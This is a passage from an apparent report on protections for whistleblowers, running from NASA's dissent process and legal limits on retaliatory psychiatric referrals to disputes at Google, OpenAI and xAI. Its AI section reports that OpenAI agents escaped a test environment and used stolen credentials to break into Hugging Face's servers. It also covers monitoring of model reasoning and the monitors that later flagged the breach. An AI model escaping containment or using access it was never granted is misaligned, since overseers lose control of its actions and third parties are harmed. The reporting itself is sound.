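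No manager had punished Rocha or questioned his sanity. He had also asked for the pictures in an earlier email that he did send. But he lacked a recognised way to make somebody above his managers consider the request. The board observed that the engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have had to show that it was safe. The engineers could not get the pictures without first proving the danger, and they needed the pictures to prove it. Pictures might not have saved the crew, although the board thought a rescue by another shuttle would have been difficult but possible if NASA had discovered the damage early.

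The board recommended an independent technical authority with its own funding and no responsibility for cost or schedule. NASA eventually gave this role to specialists in engineering, safety and health who work alongside each project but report through a separate chain of command. The project manager does not control their funding and needs their agreement on matters of safety. If astronauts' lives are at risk, the astronauts must also consent.

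NASA also created a formal dissent process open to any member of a project team. Someone who disagrees with a decision can accept it, support it while recording her disagreement, or ask for a formal dissent. In a formal dissent, she and the person she disagrees with write a joint statement of the facts they agree on, their opposing positions and their recommendations. The statement goes to the next level of management and of the technical authority. She receives a written decision, which becomes part of the project's records, and can appeal as far as the head of NASA.

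Everyone involved knows the dissenter's name, so this process relies on protecting her rather than keeping her anonymous. It would have suited Rocha's problem well, because writing down the agreed facts would have shown that nobody knew the state of the wing, and a manager would have had to give a reason for not looking.

The 2006 launch of the shuttle Discovery is the clearest evidence that objections now reach the head of NASA. The agency's chief engineer, Chris Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both advised against launching because foam might come off another part of the fuel tank. Michael Griffin, who ran NASA, heard their objections and overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter at the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. Their objections went on the record, and they did not try to block the launch. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

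A right to be heard does not include a veto, and an agency that gave every objector one might never launch, so Griffin's decision doesn't prove that dissent changed nothing. Scolese and O'Connor were far more senior than Rocha, so their case can't show whether an ordinary engineer would use the process. The safe landing doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a flight with a one in 50 chance of disaster still usually lands safely.

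The same caution applies to the shuttle's later record. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the 22 flights after Columbia. If the risk had stayed at two losses per 113 flights, the chance of 22 safe flights in a row would still have been about 68 per cent. NASA also redesigned the tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit during those years, so even a much longer run of safe flights could not have shown how much the dissent process contributed.

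## Legal and medical safeguards against reprisal in government and health care

NASA's formal dissent process works only if nobody punishes the dissenter afterwards. In government and health care, laws and special offices are supposed to prevent such punishment. Some rules on psychiatric referral forbid managers to order an examination because an employee made a report, so proving a breach requires establishing the manager's motive. Other rules restrict when anyone may order an examination, whatever the motive, and breaches of these are much easier to prove.

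### Psychiatric examinations in the US civil service

The U.S. Code lists the "personnel actions" that a federal manager may not take, or threaten to take, because an employee disclosed wrongdoing or danger. They include transfers, reassignments, significant changes in duties and "a decision to order psychiatric testing or examination". Looking at an employee's medical record as part of a reprisal is also illegal.

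An employee qualifies for protection only if she reasonably believed that her information showed a breach of the law, gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The test is whether a disinterested observer who knew everything she knew or could easily have found out could reasonably have reached the same conclusion. An employee who ignored a log she could easily have opened is therefore judged as if she had read it.

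This protection does not cover employees who merely think a lawful policy is unwise, or staff of the FBI, the CIA, the National Security Agency and several other intelligence agencies. People whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing must also demonstrate that a manager acted in reprisal for reports they made in the normal course of their work.

An employee who fails to meet even one criterion in these definitions gets no redress unless she has some other right of appeal, according to the Merit Systems Protection Board's *Whistleblower Protection for Federal Employees* (2010). In 2001, for example, a federal appeals court held that an employee who reports misconduct to the person responsible has not made a "disclosure", because that person already knows about it. Under that ruling, the evaluator's email to the head of release might have gone unprotected if she had worked in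 a federal laboratory, even though he was the person best placed to fix the problem. The Code now protects reports to supervisors and to people who took part in the wrongdoing.

A separate regulation, which FindLaw (2025) reproduces, limits the examinations themselves. An agency can usually order a current employee to see a doctor only if her job has medical standards or physical requirements and objective evidence casts doubt on whether she still meets them. A psychiatric examination also requires either that the job's standards include psychiatric assessment, or that a general medical examination has found no physical explanation for behaviour that may affect safe and efficient work, endanger other people or expose the agency's operations and computer systems to threats. The examiner must be a certified psychiatrist or a licensed psychologist, and may consider only whether the employee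 is mentally fit for her duties.

Under this rule, the evaluator's manager could probably not send her to a psychiatrist, because a job testing software is unlikely to have medical standards. If it did, he would need objective evidence about her capacity to do the job, and a doctor would first have to look for a physical cause. The reference to computer systems is the weakest part of the rule, because a manager could describe almost any unhappy employee with access to sensitive files as a threat to those systems.

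*Fitness for Duty Exams* describes a federal employee whose agency declared her unfit for a second time in October 2009 and demanded further psychiatric evaluations. When she refused, the agency recorded her as absent without leave. She appealed, and an administrative judge found that the agency had no authority to order the examination. A judge can decide whether an agency has that authority by comparing the regulation with the job, without establishing why her managers ordered the examination. But she still had to bring an appeal, and she was already off work by then.

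There is no good measure of how often agencies break these rules. Turner (2021), in *Constable Kimberly Cadarette*, writes that agencies still order examinations the regulations don't allow, but gives no count. The limits grew out of the 1978 congressional hearings at which Soeken testified, so they were well established by 2010. That year, some federal employees still listed fitness-for-duty examinations among the reprisals they had suffered, though some of those examinations may have been lawful.

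Turner's main story comes from Ottawa, where the American rules do not apply. Kimberly Cadarette, a police constable, reported sexual harassment in 2007. The force took her gun and sent her to a psychologist. According to Turner, the man she saw was an impostor using a real psychologist's name, and she learned this only 14 years later. Her case suggests that requiring a licensed examiner offers practical protection.

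Employees also have to know the rules exist. In 2010, 55 per cent of respondents to the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's survey said their agency had taught them their rights as whistleblowers. Of that group, 74 per cent thought the protections against reprisal were adequate, compared with 14 per cent of those whose agency had not taught them. The training may have reassured people, but agencies that train their staff well may also treat them better.

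### Evaluations of US service members

A service member has less freedom to refuse a mental health evaluation. Under the Department of War's *Mental Health Evaluations of Service Members* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, a commander's direction to undergo one has the same status as any other military order. Nobody may order an evaluation as a reprisal for a lawful protected communication. A Department of Defense directive that carried out laws of 1990 and 1992 contained a similar ban. A service member who commits a reprisal can be punished under military law for disobeying an order or regulation, according to a guide from the Department of Defense's inspector general.

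The 2026 instruction also restricts who can order an evaluation. A commander must be a commissioned officer, and any other supervisor must be at least a major, or the naval or civilian equivalent. But they are all in the service member's chain of supervision, which may include the person she complained about. The permitted grounds include any change in behaviour that might have a mental cause. Whoever orders the evaluation isn't required to consult a mental health specialist before deciding. In a non-emergency case, they must tell the service member when and where to go, but the listed steps don't include telling her why.

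Commanders need some of this latitude. A suicidal soldier may have a weapon, and the instruction rightly requires an emergency referral as soon as possible when someone seems likely to cause serious injury. The same latitude is harder to justify when there is no emergency. A commander who has made a whistleblower's life miserable can cite her irritability as his reason for the referral, and an investigator then has to work out whether he was worried or vindictive.

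### The European list of reprisals

The list of banned reprisals in the European Union directive's chapter on *Protection Measures* includes medical and psychiatric referrals as well as "transfer of duties, change of location of place of work", which would cover Clement's move. An employee doesn't need to show that she lost pay, because a reduction in wages is only one of the many forms of retaliation listed.

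Unlike the American regulation, the list does not specify when an employer may order an examination, so the outcome of a dispute over a referral still depends on the employer's reasons.

The same chapter of *Protection Measures* also requires member states to give whistleblowers free, independent advice and effective help from the authorities. That help can include a certificate that the person qualifies for protection, if national law provides for one. A certificate could be useful well before a case reaches court. If the evaluator could show one to the personnel department on the day it proposed her transfer, the department would have to consider whether the transfer was legal before going ahead. However, the directive's text is not evidence of what employers do in practice.

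### Who has to prove what

An employer can nearly always find a lawful reason for a transfer or dismissal, so the result of a case often depends on who loses when the evidence is unclear. Many whistleblower laws therefore use burden shifting, the rule that decided Petitt's case. Once the employee shows that her report contributed to the decision, the employer must prove that it would have made the same decision without the report.

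Orr & Reno's *Employers Beware* gives an example from Amtrak, the American passenger railway. After an employee raised safety concerns related to tunnel projects, Amtrak told him it was eliminating his position, then dismissed him when he could not find another job there. If he could show that raising the concerns contributed to the decision, Amtrak had to prove that it would have cut the post anyway. A list of redundant posts that managers had drawn up before he spoke would be good evidence of that. In 2017 the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) found that Amtrak had retaliated and ordered it to reinstate him and pay $892,551 in back pay, damages and costs.

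Suppose a judge in a similar case thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the employer would have cut the post anyway. If the employee had to prove that he would otherwise have kept his job, he would lose. Under burden shifting, the employer loses, because 60 per cent falls well short of the "clear and convincing" proof required by several American laws, including the one Petitt used. Some employers who would have cut the post anyway will therefore lose. That is a drawback, but employers can reduce it by recording their reasons before they act, whereas employees usually can't see the records.

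Burden shifting helps only people whose cases get far enough for someone to weigh the evidence. OSHA made determinations in 3,271 whistleblower cases in the 2014 financial year. It dismissed 51 per cent, employees withdrew 22 per cent, and 13 per cent ended in a settlement between employee and employer, according to Safety News Alert's *More companies in violation of whistleblower laws*. A dismissal doesn't prove that a complaint was baseless, since Labor Department investigators dismissed Petitt's complaint before a judge ruled in her favour.

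### Pausing a penalty

An employee may win her case too late. Suppose the evaluator's company moves her to the manuals team and a court reverses the transfer two years later. The model she warned about will have been on sale for most of that time, her knowledge of the tests will be out of date, and her colleagues will have learned not to send emails like hers.

The US Office of Special Counsel, an independent agency, investigates and prosecutes reprisals against federal employees and receives disclosures of wrongdoing, according to Zuckerman Law's *OSC's Role in Protecting Whistleblowers* (2014). If it has reasonable grounds to believe that a personnel action is a reprisal, it can ask the Merit Systems Protection Board to pause the action for 45 days while it investigates. Employees can also take their own cases to the Board, usually after going to the Office of Special Counsel first. They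 can challenge an action that an agency has only proposed, under the U.S. Code's *Individual right of action in certain reprisal cases* (2020). Since an order for a psychiatric examination counts as a personnel action, an employee can in principle contest it before seeing the psychiatrist.

A pause usually does the employer little harm, because a legitimate transfer of the evaluator can still go ahead six weeks later. Meanwhile, she keeps her access to the logs while somebody finds out whether the transfer is a reprisal. A pause is riskier when the employee may be dangerous. A tribunal that paused Petitt's examination would not have wanted her to fly in the meantime, but it could have kept her on the ground with full pay while somebody checked Nabors's account.

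However, few employees who suffer reprisals turn to the Office of Special Counsel. In the Board's 2010 survey, 9 per cent of those who perceived a reprisal or threat complained to the office, up from 2 per cent in 1992. By comparison, 38 per cent complained to a more senior manager and 26 per cent did nothing. Clement complained to the office after his reassignment but still left the Interior Department. The office's independence is also less secure than the law suggests. In 2025 President Trump removed its head, Hampton Dellinger, before Dellinger's term ended.

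The Department of Veterans Affairs has had an internal office for accountability and whistleblower protection since 2017, which handles complaints about the department. In 2019 the department's inspector general found serious failures in the office's work, including in how it protected whistleblowers from retaliation.

### Guardians in England's health service

Health care organisations in England take a less legalistic approach by appointing Freedom to Speak Up Guardians, who listen to staff in confidence, support them and press managers for a response. Staff can approach Guardians about anything that gets in the way of good care, without having to work out whether their concern meets a legal definition.

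The network grew from about 200 guardians in 2017 to 1,519 in March 2026, serving 820 organisations, according to the National Guardian's Office's *Annual Report April 2025* (2026). Cases rose from 7,087 in the year to March 2018 to 38,158 in the year to March 2025. This mostly shows that more people had a guardian to go to, because the number of guardians rose even faster than cases did. Staff raised 18,113 cases between April and September 2025, almost the same number as in those months of 2024.

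Only 17 per cent of those cases involved patient safety or quality of care, while 42 per cent involved inappropriate attitudes and behaviour and 39 per cent involved workers' own safety or wellbeing. A channel like this will inevitably receive many reports about things other than dangers to patients. People can also use it to raise matters they would not mention elsewhere. At one ambulance service, a worker had told others fragments of an account of sexual assault but gave the full account only to the guardian, whose independence and confidentiality the worker trusted.

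Guardians recorded signs that someone had suffered for speaking up, which they call detriment, in 475 cases, or 2.6 per cent. That is far lower than in the surveys where a fifth or more of whistleblowers report bad treatment, but it is a poor measure of the risk to somebody who speaks up. An employee often goes to a guardian before her managers know about her concern, so any retaliation may come after the guardian has recorded the case. Guardians also can't easily follow up the 12 per cent of cases that were anonymous.

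Of the 5,304 people who gave feedback, 74 per cent said they would speak up again. This figure may also be too flattering, because there were only about three responses for every ten cases and people who felt let down may have been less likely to reply.

The health service's 2025 staff survey also covers people who never contacted a guardian. Its score for speaking up fell to a five-year low. Many more employees felt safe raising a concern than believed their employer would act on it.

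| Type of concern | Feel safe raising it | Trust the employer to act |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe clinical practice | 71.1% | 55.5% |
| Any concern | 61.5% | 47.6% |

The survey can't show whether guardians made things better or worse, since hospitals were under heavy pressure and nobody knows what the scores would have been without guardians. But the gap between the columns fits the limits of the role. Guardians can make it easier to raise a concern about a ward with too few nurses, but they have no power to hire nurses or to stop a manager from disciplining the person who raised it. The national office took 184 support calls from guardians in the year to March 2026, and 37 per cent came from guardians who needed help with the role, often because senior staff gave them little support or time.

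The national office closed on 30 June 2026, after a government-commissioned review of patient safety. Guardians remain, and the 2026/27 standard contract for health service providers still requires them, but employers now have more responsibility for their own arrangements. NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* explains that NHS England, which runs the health service, took over the basic training and the national data, while the Care Quality Commission, the health care regulator, checks the arrangements when it inspects hospital trusts. The national office's reviews of particular problems have stopped. NHS England has paused national data collection from family doctors' practices and independent providers for a year, so any problems there will be harder to see.

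During the consultation on these changes, some people worried that guardians would be reluctant to ask NHS England for confidential advice, because it also acts as a regulator. NHS England promised to keep the advice separate from its work on whistleblowers' cases. It is too early to know whether guardians believe that promise.

### When losing a job costs less

All these safeguards try to prevent or reverse retaliation, but it may also be possible to reduce the harm it does. Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, studied what happened to workplace safety complaints in the United States after large increases in unemployment benefits. Higher benefits don't make it harder to dismiss a whistleblower, but they leave her with more money if she is dismissed.

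Employees filed more complaints with the safety regulator after benefits rose. The regulator also found more violations and imposed more penalties, so at least some of the additional complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in companies with poor employee relations, weak internal controls and weak monitoring, where retaliation is more likely. One would expect this pattern if fear of dismissal had been keeping employees quiet.

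According to a seminar summary, *The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing* also rules out the possibility that higher unemployment benefits made employers behave worse. It estimates that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9 per cent. That figure needs some caution, because no law works perfectly and the study observed only changes in benefits. A whistleblower who keeps her job may still face shunning and bad reviews, which unemployment benefits do nothing to offset.

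When losing a job becomes more costly, the reverse seems to happen. *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (Dahl and Knepper, 2021) examined what happened when North Carolina halved its unemployment programme after the 2008 financial crisis. Sexual harassment complaints became over 30 per cent more selective, meaning that people reported stronger cases and kept quiet about weaker ones.

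A manager could easily mistake this for an improvement. Suppose employees file 100 complaints and investigators find merit in 30. Benefits then fall, and employees file only 60 complaints, of which 24 have merit. The share with merit has risen from 30 to 40 per cent, even though employees filed six fewer valid complaints.

### Penalties and protection on paper

More complaints are useful only if they lead to less harm, and few studies of whistleblower protection measure harm directly. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2024) measures it through injuries. American employers have traditionally been able to dismiss most workers for any reason. From the 1970s, courts in many states made an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. The exception came to cover workers who claimed compensation for an injury and, from 1981,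 whistleblowers. Only California had the exception in 1970, but 42 states had it by 1990.

Because states adopted the exception at different times, Johnson and colleagues could compare changes in injury rates in states that had just adopted it with changes elsewhere over the same years. In a 2022 draft, they found that the exception reduced workplace injuries and illnesses by 11 to 13 per cent, starting the year after adoption. Employers also complied better with safety regulations. The study can't separate the effect of protecting whistleblowers from that of protecting injured workers who claimed compensation, but it is still among the best evidence that a ban on retaliation can prevent harm.

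Laws that state legislatures passed for the same purpose had weaker and less consistent effects. They reduced injuries more in states where employers faced larger penalties. Under the court-made exception, a dismissed worker could sue for punitive damages, which are meant to punish the employer and can far exceed lost wages. By contrast, employers pay no fine for breaking the main federal ban on retaliating against workers who complain to OSHA. In 1990, fewer than 10 per cent of OSHA inspectors said workers could definitely complain without fear.

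Safeguards seem to work better when someone independent of the employee's managers can make retaliation expensive or stop it. Courts could do this with punitive damages, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did it at Millstone by keeping the plant closed. The Veterans Affairs office had a mandate but belonged to the department it was meant to police. Guardians are easy to approach but can't halt a penalty, and the military ban on reprisals leaves the decision to refer with the commander. These institutions differ in too many other ways to show how much each feature matters. The evidence for strong penalties is the most solid, because Johnson and colleagues could compare many states. The evidence for quick decisions and pauses comes mainly from cases that lacked them, such as that of Petitt, who was grounded for a year and a half before Delta reinstated her.

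Workers also need help to use their rights. The court-made exception reduced injuries much more at unionised employers than at others, and much less in states whose laws weakened unions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this is because unions tell workers about the law and help them file claims, so employers have more reason to expect injured workers to use it.

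## The record at AI companies

Disputes between AI companies and their internal dissenters are recent, and hardly any have reached a judge. In Petitt's case, a judge read her managers' emails and heard the managers testify under oath. The evidence about AI companies is mostly public statements by the two sides, news reports that rely on unnamed sources, and one lawsuit that no jury has heard. It often establishes what happened and in what order, but seldom why a company acted as it did.

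### Lemoine's claim about LaMDA

Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's responsible AI group, began testing the conversational language model LaMDA for hateful speech in 2021. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences of its own. In 2022 he presented his evidence, mostly conversations with the model, to Google executives, who investigated the claim and rejected it. Google placed him on paid leave in June, shortly before The Washington Post published his story and he posted a long transcript online. Google dismissed him in July.

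Neither side disputes this sequence. Google said it dismissed Lemoine because he had persistently violated its employment and data security policies, including the duty to safeguard product information. He had disclosed at least the transcript, which anyone could read. Lemoine told The New York Times that people at Google had repeatedly questioned his sanity and asked whether he had seen a psychiatrist recently. The newspaper also reported that the company had suggested he take mental health leave, which falls short of ordering a psychiatric examination. No court appears to have ruled on any of this.

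Most experts thought Lemoine was wrong about LaMDA. The model had learned to produce plausible replies from an enormous amount of human writing, in which people constantly describe their feelings. A model without any experiences would therefore talk about feelings too, particularly in response to leading questions. Suppose LaMDA had a 95 per cent chance of producing a moving conversation about the fear of death if it was sentient, and a 90 per cent chance if it was not. Reading such a conversation should then raise the odds of sentience by only about 6 per cent, too little to persuade most doubters. Lemoine was probably wrong, but nobody can be certain because there is no agreed test for sentience.

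By its own account, Google did much of what a company should do with such a claim. Ethicists and engineers reviewed it, told Lemoine that the evidence did not support it, and discussed it with him for months. It might also have helped if a colleague had asked LaMDA, in equally leading terms, why it was not sentient. If its answer had been just as fluent, Lemoine would have had to concede that his transcripts were poor evidence or say what else had convinced him. Google could also have told him in writing what evidence would change its position, and let an outside specialist on consciousness read the exchange under a confidentiality agreement.

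His managers could also have warned him that he would lose his job for publishing transcripts, whether or not he was right about LaMDA, and kept any worry about his health out of that discussion. He might still have gone to the press, since even a good answer might not have satisfied him. But Google could then have dismissed him for the disclosure without anyone wondering whether it was punishing him for his belief.

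### Aschenbrenner and Beiermeister at OpenAI

OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024. The Information first reported the firing in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*. Aschenbrenner gave his own account on a podcast that June, and thezvi summarises it point by point in *OpenAI #8*.

Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI was doing too little to protect its models and research secrets from spies, especially Chinese ones. After a serious security incident, he sent it to the board, and the personnel department gave him an official warning for doing so. The company later went through his communications. Its main charge was that, about six months earlier, he had shared a brainstorming document with outside researchers. He replied that he had removed the confidential parts first and that colleagues often shared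 documents this way. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual work) by 2027 or 2028, which he said the company had already made public.

He also said someone at OpenAI had told him he was being fired, rather than warned again, "because of the security memo". If a court believed him, the remark would be strong evidence that the memo had contributed to his dismissal. But he is the only public witness to the remark, and OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure. No court has settled the matter. His own account also includes other possible motives for firing him. He had declined to sign a staff letter calling for the board to resign, and he was about to receive equity worth nearly $1 million.

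Companies have a serious argument for policing leaks strictly. In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company employees asked employers not to punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, replied that such disclosures "can be outright dangerous" and that the proposal would leave the decision to each employee's judgement. For example, an explanation of how a model's safeguards fail could help someone defeat them. Aschenbrenner would presumably agree in part, since his memo called for better protection of secrets. The argument is much weaker when an employee takes a concern to the company's own board.

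OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive, in early January 2026. She had opposed a planned mode that would let ChatGPT hold adult conversations and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another*. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reported that OpenAI accused her of sexually discriminating against a male colleague, and that she called the accusation "absolutely false".

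A discrimination charge is harder to assess than an irregular expense claim, because it may come from an employee who also deserves protection for reporting in good faith. Beiermeister's criticism of a product would not have justified OpenAI in either ignoring or believing a complaint against her. The company has not disclosed when the charge arose, who first raised it or how it had treated others who faced similar charges, and no court or agency appears to have examined the matter.

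### Kim's complaint against xAI

On 9 June 2026 Devin Kim sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, alleging that it fired him for his safety warnings. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reported the suit two days later. His complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), is long and specific, but his lawyers wrote it to win the case, and it leaves out xAI's side.

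Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. After a promotion that December, he reported to Jimmy Ba, a co-founder. By Kim's account, he complained repeatedly that the company was neglecting safety and that its chatbot, Grok, might help people make bombs or biological weapons. Ba allegedly replied that "AI safety is useless". In June 2025 Kim and Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser, began studying whether Grok was politically biased and whether it treated racial groups differently.

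Kim alleges that he sent a report on this work to the legal department in August and gave Musk an update on Friday 12 September. He was due to present the work to the company's leaders the following week. On Monday evening Ba took him to an interview room and said the safety project was "not working out". Kim phoned Hendrycks, who said there was no basis for dismissing him. Ba had Kim end the call and told him he was fired. Later that night, according to Kim, Hendrycks called to say he had argued with Ba again and that Ba had repeatedly changed his reason for the firing.

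If the case reaches trial, Hendrycks could be a better witness than Kim on this point, because he heard the changing reasons himself and isn't suing anyone. Ba no longer has a job at xAI to protect, although he still has his own conduct to defend. He left in February 2026, and Musk implied that he had pushed Ba out, Tech Brew reported.

Kim also alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop him from receiving equity it had promised, a motive unrelated to safety. Both motives could be real, but xAI's lawyers may use the equity claim to cast doubt on the safety claim. Kim believed that Musk wanted proper safety testing and that Ba was ignoring those instructions. If he was right, his manager could dismiss him even though he had the most powerful person in the company on his side, which is discouraging for other dissenters. He wrote to Musk that night to ask for his job back and got no reply.

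Kim's lawyers call his concerns "remarkably prescient". In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", which xAI blamed on bad code. In the months after Kim's dismissal, users had it produce sexual images of people, including minors, without their consent. These episodes support his general claim that Grok had too few safeguards, but they are weaker evidence for his specific warnings, because neither involved weapons and the Hitler posts are only indirectly connected to his research on bias. His lawyers argue that xAI gave Grok clumsy instructions to counter a supposed bias instead of correcting the one he had warned about.

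### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that a swarm of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026).

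Months before the Hugging Face incident, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no security measures. The New York Times, which had seen messages, reported the exchange on 29 September. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces the opening of the Times story.

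In their reported reply, the executives explained why they were in a hurry but did not address whether the monitoring was good enough. To answer the employees, they would have had to name the systems that were monitoring the tests, or admit that there were none and give a reason for accepting the risk.

These warnings look more impressive in hindsight. A large AI company probably receives many complaints about its testing, and journalists went looking for the ones that came before a disaster. The employees also don't seem to have predicted a break-in at another company. But they had said that monitoring was inadequate during testing, and that is when the models escaped, so their concern looks valid. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also missed several later signs, weeks before the breach, that its models were exploiting security flaws and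 getting out of their test environments.

According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI said in October that its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead when it replayed the episode. The replay was an easy test because the company already knew what the monitors needed to catch, but it suggests that better monitoring could have given staff a day or more to intervene.

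OpenAI appears to have ignored the two employees, and nobody has reported that it punished them. The opening of the newspaper's article does not name them, and there is no evidence that they were among the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed soon afterwards.

### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI had also asked METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, to examine the breach independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies Wang as a programme manager on the safety team.

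The three had also argued for keeping AI models monitorable. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person or another program can check that text for signs of trouble. In early September The Information published an article about Astra, a new OpenAI model whose design reportedly improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak and set out to find the source, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises a later Wall Street Journal report.

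By that account, OpenAI's security team called the three into meetings in September, asked them to unlock their personal phones and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Constantin reports that the company found they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt.

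OpenAI first said publicly that the three researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem extended beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It has not publicly identified the information or the policies. The researchers say they received more specific explanations when they lost their jobs.

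| | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|
| **Korbak** | The way he communicated with METR. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing. | Talking to METR was his job. |
| **Balesni** | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took to imply that he had leaked company secrets. | He never shared company secrets, and he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. |
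| **Wang** | She accessed an executive's email. | OpenAI gave her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes. |

On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny being the source for The Information's article and say they had no motive, since it undermined their own efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits to unmonitorable designs. They write that they had also heard rumours that they had shared a board-level memo, but that nobody at OpenAI ever raised this with them.

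The letter ends by recommending that OpenAI place outside safety auditors within the company, as it had promised in September, and not make its models any harder to monitor. It also recommends that OpenAI support open discussion with outside researchers and set clear rules for it. Chan reported that OpenAI replied the next day, saying that it agreed with the recommendations and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to NPR, a research leader had already told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

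The researchers' denial does not rule out OpenAI's account. They write that Balesni acted within the company's norms "as they stood at the time", and that OpenAI was still working out its policies during the Hugging Face investigation. A written rule may have forbidden something that people on the safety team did routinely. If so, the three could have broken the rule, as OpenAI says, and still had good reason to think their conduct was acceptable. A company that wants to start enforcing a neglected rule can announce the change first.

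OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish the details, which could reveal the secrets it wants to protect or complicate a lawsuit. But those reasons don't prevent it from telling the employees themselves. If Korbak's account is accurate, he lost his job without learning which message was the problem, so he could not have pointed out any mistake OpenAI had made. Petitt had the same difficulty when Delta kept Nabors's statement from her.

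### What the Signal chats can show

Setting messages to disappear is weak evidence of what anybody wrote. Someone leaking secrets would do it, but so would many people who work on security, because a stolen phone could otherwise expose years of conversations. The setting also harms both sides, since neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use deleted messages to prove whether anyone leaked.

Greenblatt's job makes the chats still harder to interpret. NPR reported that OpenAI had allowed researchers from METR and Redwood to examine internal records about the Hugging Face breach. A message about that investigation might have been part of the work, but one about Astra's design might have been a serious breach of confidence. An outsider would need to know each message's subject and date to tell the difference.

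The company had another reason to be nervous. Free Press Journal reports that, a few weeks before the dismissals, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a meeting room executives used. An employer in that position will probably look harder for leaks from anyone.

The most useful evidence would be how OpenAI treated everyone else. Retaliation would be unlikely if OpenAI checked the phones of all the people who knew about Astra's design and dismissed everyone who had kept similar chats, but its explanation would be much harder to believe if it checked only those who had campaigned against such designs. Wang's access to an executive's inbox has no obvious connection with Signal or METR, so either OpenAI found several unrelated breaches by people who happened to share a view, or it looked unusually closely at people with that view.

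It is also unclear which warning OpenAI would have been punishing. Petitt handed in a 43-page report, and Kim lists his complaints month by month. Korbak and colleagues instead describe a position they argued for and a way of working with outsiders. An employer can retaliate against someone for either, but retaliation is harder to prove without a specific report and a date.

The three write that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. They know these people, but they also have an interest in making the claim, and nobody has published a measurement of this fear. Open disagreement was certainly common at OpenAI before the dismissals. Korbak and colleagues mention that 394 of its employees signed a July petition to slow the development of the most advanced AI. If far fewer signed a similar petition now, that would be some evidence of fear, although people might also have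 changed their minds or grown tired of petitions.

### The questions from Congress

On 10 August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, led dozens of members of Congress in asking OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic about their security lapses. In September he complained that neither company had been open enough (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026).

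On 29 October Casar and nineteen other House Democrats wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the company's decision "to fire apparent whistleblowers". They asked what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They pointed out that OpenAI's 31 August reply to an earlier letter had not mentioned the two employees' warnings about monitoring. They wanted Altman to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to maintain a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there was independent oversight.

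The letter is the closest thing to outside scrutiny the dismissals have received, but it isn't a finding. Its signatories all belong to one party and relied at least partly on press reports. The promise they requested is also very broad, because "safety information" could include instructions for making a weapon. Their factual questions are more useful, since a full answer could show whether the company had treated the three differently from their colleagues. OpenAI does not appear to have published its answers, which were due on 13 November.

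### Reorganised teams

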